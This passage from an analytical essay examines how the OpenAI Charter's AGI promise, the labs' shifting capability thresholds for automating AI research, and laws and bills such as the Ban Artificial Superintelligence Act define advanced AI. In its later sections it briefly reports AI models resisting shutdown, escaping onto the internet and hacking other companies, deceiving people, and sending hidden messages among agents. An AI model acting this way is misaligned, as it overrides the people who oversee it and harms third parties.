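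OpenAI and Anthropic were not moving towards cooperation. According to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), Anthropic had refused to give the US government unrestricted military access to its AI. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, the day after Altman's interview.

### Is the promise still in force?

The charter gained some legal backing during OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, reviewed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions for not objecting, including that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter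 "one of the key concessions that we got".

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI under which the new public benefit corporation (PBC) will publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

This protection has gaps. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that legally establishes a company, and it is not. The California memorandum requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit agrees to change the mission in the company's "Delaware charter", but that phrase means the certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter, which has no similar notice requirement. The memorandum is also unclear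 about whether OpenAI must keep the text it posted in October 2025 or could publish an amended version.

The attorneys general could still sue OpenAI for breaking its agreements with them. If it deleted the charter, they would have a fairly simple case. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI should have stopped competing, since a court would have to decide what AGI means, how close a rival is to building it, and whether that rival shares OpenAI's values.

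On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, Altman published "Our principles", which leaves out the promise. He writes instead that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

That overstates what Altman announced, though it may describe OpenAI's intentions. He did not withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August with the promise intact. The promise therefore still formally stood, even though Altman no longer treated it as important enough to include in the April principles. He also pledged to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, so if he meant to abandon the promise, he should have said so and given a reason.

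The new wording is weaker mainly because it lets OpenAI collaborate with a rival on safety while still competing with it for customers. It also sets no condition that would require OpenAI to act. But it may be easier to use, because companies could start working together in response to a dangerous capability without agreeing that AGI is near, and the other project would not have to be ahead of OpenAI.

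### Was the vagueness useful?

Neither of these vague triggers worked, which is the case against using them. OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the Microsoft contract, and it has announced no agreement to assist a competitor. The Decoder complains that the October deal made AGI a label for the two companies to apply or withdraw. It also reports that, in another conversation, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point. If OpenAI defines the goal after seeing the result, it can hardly miss it.

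On the other hand, OpenAI and Microsoft could not have written a good test in 2019, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like or how companies would make money from it. A more exact test could have been worse, as the $100 billion test suggests. The loose clause gave both companies a reason to negotiate, and they agreed on new terms twice within six months. Microsoft secured rights to technology built after AGI, and OpenAI later became free to sell through other cloud providers.

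This is a good defence of the contract but a weak one of the charter, because vagueness mostly helps the company that made a promise when only that company can interpret it. Microsoft and OpenAI could each demand something in return for giving up the AGI clause. The charter's promise is meant to benefit humanity, which cannot negotiate for itself. The attorneys general represented the public in 2025 and preserved the charter, but not the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

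The vagueness of the term AGI only partly explains what happened to the AGI clause. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI avoided new deals that end at AGI because AGI seemed near, not because it was hard to define. Even if the contract had contained a perfect test for AGI, both companies would have had billions of dollars at stake as OpenAI came close to passing it, and they might well have renegotiated.

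A clear trigger can also cause problems. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit received the right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Once the shares trade publicly, anyone will be able to check whether that has happened. But Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, and the nonprofit's safety committee is the body that can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

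## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly avoid the word AGI. A company instead names a particular dangerous ability and says which precautions it will take once a model has it. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if–then commitments". If a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model.

Capability thresholds let a company match its precautions to the danger. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons is dangerous even if it can't do anyone's job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) argues for putting the strictest safeguards on the riskiest models and allowing more flexibility with the rest. If a company's commitments took effect only when it reached AGI, all the precautions would begin at once, too late for some of the dangers.

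The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who developed the idea with the evaluation group METR in 2023, describes another aim, which is to push a company to hurry to build protections once it has said a model would be unsafe without them. In this view, the promise doesn't have to be ironclad, because falling short would be embarrassing. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, went further and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

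Capability thresholds depend on dangerous abilities being easier to define than AGI. Automating AI research is a hard test of whether they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this ability, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner.

### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic added a capability threshold for AI research in October 2024. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross it by fully automating the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in software.

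In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. The lower one kept the criterion about entry-level researchers, and the higher one kept the criterion of dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. It estimated that each year computing power had grown 4.2 times, better algorithms had contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after training a factor of 3. The product is about 35 times a year, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times.

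In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its reference to an entry-level researcher. The new version had one threshold for AI research, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the rate of progress. Better software is only one source of progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the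 required speed-up for researchers is the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times, and somewhat more because new ideas get harder to find. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but even half that speed-up would be well above a doubling of productivity.

The April version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also changed the baseline from the pace of 2018–2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It added a second way for models to cross the threshold, by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

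The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. To meet the threshold, progress now also has to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose a capability index rises by 20 points a year with AI's help, would rise by 10 without it, and rose by 15 at the fastest earlier pace. That would satisfy the April version's doubling condition, which requires 20 points a year, but not the July version's, which requires 30.

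| Version | What AI must do | Baseline | What Anthropic said would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower threshold | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | A remote-only researcher at Anthropic, in no stated year | Security against non-state thieves, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| March 2025, higher threshold | Make progress twice as fast | Average pace, 2018–2024 | At least security against state-level thieves, and probably a written case |
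| February 2026 | Make progress twice as fast | Pace of 2018–2024 | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, and externally reviewed risk reports |
| April 2026 | Replace all research staff, or make progress twice as fast | Current staff, or the pace expected without much help from AI | Same |
| July 2026 | Same | As in April, plus the fastest extended pace seen without much help from AI | Same |

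Anthropic's thresholds name narrower abilities than AGI, but their wording has still changed, while OpenAI's charter has defined AGI in the same words since 2018. Outsiders can follow Anthropic's changes because it publishes old versions of its policy and a log of revisions. Nobody kept a similar log as people at OpenAI began using "AGI" to mean other things.

### Comparing a model with an employee

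"Entry-level, remote-only researcher" sounds more concrete than "human-level" because it specifies a job, an employer and a level of experience, and excludes physical work. But it doesn't include a year, so its meaning can shift as AI changes what junior researchers do.

In a hypothetical laboratory, junior researchers spent 2024 writing code and running experiments. By 2026, AI does both, and the juniors spend their time deciding which of its results to believe. If the AI is bad at judging results, it has fully automated the 2024 job but not the 2026 one. A threshold defined as full automation of junior researchers' work could therefore stay out of reach for as long as the laboratory keeps finding new work for them, even if AI does far more of the research than before.

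Anthropic's current comparison with its whole research staff has the same problem. It also sets a much higher bar, since a model that could replace 95% of the staff would not meet it. The cost limit is looser, allowing AI to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI uses the same limit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* handles the moving baseline better by fixing it at 2024. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. However, OpenAI has to guess how large that effect would have been, because its researchers didn't all have such assistants in 2024.

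A model reaches "Critical", the higher level, if it is a superhuman research scientist or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

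OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and was first revised in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim of the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

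The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains what makes a research scientist "superhuman", which matters because models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. It also says that OpenAI hasn't defined the safeguards a Critical model would need. If so, the company could agree that a model had reached the Critical threshold and still have no clear duty.

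Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets one threshold for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The second threshold is lower than Anthropic's, which refers to its entire research staff, if "any team" means at least one team, but not if it means every team.

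### Tests, surveys and judgement

Anthropic originally planned to use a simpler test to rule out that a model had reached its AI research thresholds. If the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, it couldn't automate research either. Passing the test doesn't show that a model has reached the thresholds, so somebody then has to decide whether it can also do the rest of a researcher's job.

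By early 2026, models were scoring close to the top of Anthropic's automated tests, and the company had to rely more on judgement. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The policy in force at the time required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic decided that it could show this for Opus 4.6, but it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The report included much of what Anthropic would have had to put in a written case if the model had crossed the threshold.

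Anthropic's next risk report used internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are poor at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

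A staff survey can give a biased answer about whether a model has reached a threshold for replacing staff. Researchers know their own work better than outsiders do, but they may be reluctant to say that a model could replace them, and they have an interest in what the company is allowed to do next. Self-reports can also overstate a model's effect, because people easily confuse producing more with getting more done. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

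The threshold for faster progress has been just as hard to apply, even though it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a colleague. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

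The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra read METR's report and thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. People who accepted the same number and largely the same evidence still gave different verdicts, so using a precise number did not make the test objective.

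Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. The 2025 policy already covered "observed or projected" progress, so this wasn't a last-minute addition. Expectations are also a sensible basis for a safety rule, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

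The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on its risk assessments.

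OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement have had even less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities but not its capacity for self-improvement. Outside testing doesn't end arguments over a threshold, though. After an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. For a more recent model, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert opinion that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities, which is a more cautious standard than waiting until the company is sure.

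### When AI writes most of the code

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

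Whether this counts as automating AI research depends on the test. One test in the table is whether AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, the point at which Sarma and colleagues suggest governments should rethink their plans.

| Test | Did Google DeepMind meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Yes |
| AI makes most code changes without people steering or contributing | No, only about 12% |
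| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Unclear, since coding is only part of research and "substantially" could mean with or without supervision |
| AI can replace all research scientists and engineers | Almost certainly not |
| AI makes progress twice as fast | No |

Headlines about the first and last rows could therefore seem to contradict each other even when they describe the same company in the same month. The first row measures whether people or AI do the typing. AI can take over all the typing without speeding up progress if the slow part of research is waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

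In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been describing newer developments than the October account did, or he may have been more enthusiastic. Both statements could also be right. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a lot even though the index is rising no faster than before.

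Anthropic revised its threshold in July to exclude cases where overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. A company in that position might have met the April wording.

### Learning or moving the goalposts?

A company may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because a model is about to cross it. It is hard to tell which from timing alone, because companies often discover that a definition is ambiguous only when they have to apply it. Honest revisions therefore also tend to come when a model is close to the threshold.

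In July, Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet, one week before the date by which METR thinks the company's models may have crossed it. The new wording also requires that the trend "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, where the April wording said "could".

Anthropic had a reasonable argument, however. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, and steady progress isn't good evidence of that. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later it declared that it had met the stricter version, which is evidence against the idea that it tightened the wording to avoid ever crossing the threshold, though the revision may have delayed the declaration. A critic could also argue that AI that doubles the pace of research is dangerous even if other obstacles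 are slowing progress, because progress could jump once those obstacles go away.

The February revision looks more suspicious. On 10 February Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold, and on 24 February it removed that threshold, leaving only a far more demanding one. But the removal may do little harm, because the main duty attached to the old threshold was to explain how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and the new policy requires regular risk reports on that subject whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

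The burden of proof also changed. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. Under the 2026 versions, the threshold for AI research applies once Anthropic determines that it has been met. A borderline case such as 1.97 would tend to count as a crossing under the old rule but not under the new one.

The most useful evidence about a revised threshold would be whether the company's current models, including unreleased ones, would have crossed the old one. Companies could publish this whenever they make a revision. A company had little to gain from the change if its models were nowhere near the old threshold, but if they had crossed it, the company should have to explain why the old safeguards were no longer necessary. An outside reviewer could make this assessment without publishing confidential figures.

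Internal records would help too, especially records of how close to the threshold staff thought their models were when they proposed the change. It also matters whether the reason for the change depends on anything new. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It said it had set that threshold provisionally while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the early levels of this ability weren't dangerous enough to require those safeguards. Other researchers can use evidence to dispute that claim about risk.

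Anthropic's main reason for the February rewrite was different. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause. A footnote in the 2025 policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the rewrite made this exception the general rule.

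### What crossing the threshold changed

A company can weaken the commitment attached to a threshold without changing what the threshold means. In 2025 Anthropic required that a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress be protected at least well enough to prevent theft by state-level attackers. Its current policy recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, and get better at finding ways around its safeguards.

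Anthropic had begun much of this before it declared the threshold met. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October it met its goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. This supports the original case for if–then commitments, since Anthropic may have prepared because it was approaching the threshold, but it also means that the declaration itself required little new work.

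After the declaration, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such capable models and leaves out important information. It must also delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must wait until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have. The first situation will rarely arise while several companies are close together, and the second requirement doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive.

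The most visible precaution fell outside the policy. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as voluntary.

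## General AI and superintelligence in laws and government documents

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI research four times in 21 months. Legislatures rarely revise laws that quickly, so a law that singles out advanced AI needs a test that will still work years after it passes. The main laws in force base this test on the amount of computation used to train a model. Several American bills instead define terms such as "artificial superintelligence" by a system's abilities. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", which complicates the use of such terms.

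### Counting operations

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service), but California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a "frontier model".

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold a tenth as high. It applies to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is much easier to meet than most definitions of AGI because it doesn't require comparing the model with people. If training such a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious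 incidents and protect it from theft.

A developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the same category because of its abilities. California's compute threshold is more rigid, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework, so a small company could train a frontier model without writing one.

New York's RAISE Act also uses both computation and revenue as thresholds, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

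| Law | Which models or developers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Models above 10^26 operations | Report to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later |
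| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
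| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The attraction of computation is that a developer can work it out before training begins. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

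A regulator can check a company's reported training computation against its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, kept busy 40% of the time, will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. This check doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence, and its result doesn't change if a model deliberately does badly on a test.

### What a fixed number misses

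Computation is only a proxy for ability, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given ability. Epoch AI found in 2024 that, because of better algorithms, the computation a language model needs for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, abilities that take 10^26 operations today would take about 3.6 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 after about two and a quarter years. A developer could then match today's frontier model with a tenth of the computation that California's definition requires. The true rate is uncertain, but any steady improvement would eventually have this effect.

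A fixed computation threshold can also cover models that are not among the most advanced. The European presumption is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a company releases a more capable model, but the threshold remains 10^25 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, a 2023 model, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. A new model trained with that much computation would fall under the presumption even if it were far less capable than the current leading models.

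Raising the threshold for training operations would exempt the outdated models but also more small, efficient and possibly dangerous ones. Lowering it would do the reverse, so a regulator can't correct both errors by adjusting the threshold. The European approach makes more sense because it lets the Commission add models and lets developers argue that theirs should be excluded, though it requires the judgements about ability that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

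Developers can also improve a model in ways that a measure of its own training computation may not capture. They can train a small model on the answers of a much stronger one, which is called distillation, or let a model work longer on each problem after release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models at a cost of more than $5 million. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate training data, but neither rule covers the extra time a model spends on each problem after release.

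The federal government now has a test based directly on ability. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a process for designating "covered frontier models". According to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, agencies will use classified benchmarks of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. This avoids relying on proxies for ability, but outsiders can't see where the threshold is or whether it has moved. The stakes are fairly low for now because the oversight is voluntary and involves no licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

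### AGI in defence bills

In July 2025 senators introduced S. 2604, which would have the Secretary of Defense set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 summarises the bill's definition of AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. PolicySoup's *S. 2604 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. Congress included a similar body in the defence authorisation act for 2026, but called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

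A loose definition does little harm in S. 2604. The committee would study AGI and prepare for it until the end of 2027, which it could do without knowing exactly what would count as AGI. The word "potential" helps because it lets the committee start work before AGI exists.

Problems arise when other bills use nearly the same words for something else. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes another 2025 bill, which would create a federal testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, part of the programme's purpose is to help Congress judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence". The bill describes this as AI that can match or exceed human cognition across most domains, work autonomously for long periods and perhaps modify itself to escape human control. Without the autonomy and self-modification, that description would fit what the other bill calls AGI.

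| Document | Term | Required ability | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, 2025 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | A defence committee studies it |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed human cognition across most domains, with long autonomy and perhaps self-modification | The government tests for it |
| Sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed human cognition across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | Nobody may build it |
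| Trump's order of 29 September 2026 | Super Intelligence | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions | Agencies change their wording |

The required ability hardly rises between the first three rows, while the consequences go from a committee to a ban.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes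 a British bill with a similar aim.

Accounts differ on whether the bill's main definition includes AI that only matches human cognitive performance. A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Both Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mention only systems that exceed it. That is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. Including systems that match human performance extends the definition to what many people call AGI.

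With the word "match", the ban might already cover GPT-6 Astra. The definition requires a broad range of tasks, not most or all of them, and doesn't specify which humans are the standard. A prosecutor could list many tasks on which Astra matches an ordinary person and leave out the weaknesses that might exclude it under a stricter definition of AGI.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports six such characteristics and names two, while Roll Call names three others. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also mentions subverting shutdown commands, presumably the sixth.

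| Trait | Do existing systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes for much of the work, no for the whole process |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes |
| Giving "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably some, so it depends on how much counts |
| Deceiving humans | Yes |
| Modifying its own functions | Yes in a weak sense, since agents can edit the software that runs them |
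| Subverting shutdown commands | Sometimes, in tests |

The hacking trait is the clearest case, since the sponsors themselves point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI escaped control and broke into other companies' systems. Palisade Research also found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down.

A literal reading of the deception trait could cover the poker programs that were bluffing professional players in 2017, though few people think those programs were on the way to superintelligence. A court could exclude them by requiring that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence, but it would then have to decide what could lead to superintelligence, and researchers disagree about that.

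The bill's wording on research is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason argues that "greatly" applies only to "accelerate", so a model that automates research would not have to speed it up greatly to qualify. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

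That reading is possible, but the bill refers to automating the *process*. Commenting on Anthropic's chart, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating tasks, automating tasks and automating a whole process. The chart's highest level of automation was still at 0%. If the trait means automating the whole process, no existing system has it on that basis, and prosecutors would have to rely on the words "greatly accelerate". METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled might be enough to meet that wording.

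### Would it criminalise today's AI?

Reason's charge is largely correct for the most capable models. When the sponsors announced the bill, they claimed that current models can hack into computers and automate research, and a system needs only one such trait to be banned. The ban also covers possessing or funding such a system, so someone who had downloaded a freely available model that is good at hacking might be at legal risk.

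The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a frank statement such as OpenAI's that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities could become evidence against the company. That would give developers a reason to test less or record less of what they find.

The sponsors would probably accept part of the charge, because they want to stop some existing work. Their announcement describes an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quote earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and argue that none of the companies has backed up its promise. Casar told reporters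 that the bill would not pause all AI. The proposed department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by making it safer.

Their evidence justifies acting before anyone builds a superintelligence, and any law that does so must apply to systems that aren't superintelligent yet. But the evidence doesn't support wording that treats a slight ability the same as a dangerous one. The bill would be easier to defend if it said "substantial uplift" or used a list of tests that the department could set, and it could still apply before a catastrophe.

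In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason objects that the phrase appears only once in the existing bill, which never defines it. Narayanan thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computation. A regulator could at least watch for it inside a company. But the definition would have to specify how much human involvement breaks the loop, or a laboratory could comply by having an employee approve each new model without reviewing it.

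### One word for all AI

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Roll Call, Trump had complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in.

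The order doesn't change the legal definition of AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It uses the existing definition in title 15 of the US Code, which covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set (CounselStack, *Definitions*). A spam filter fits this definition, so the government's term for it is now "Super Intelligence", even though it can only filter spam.

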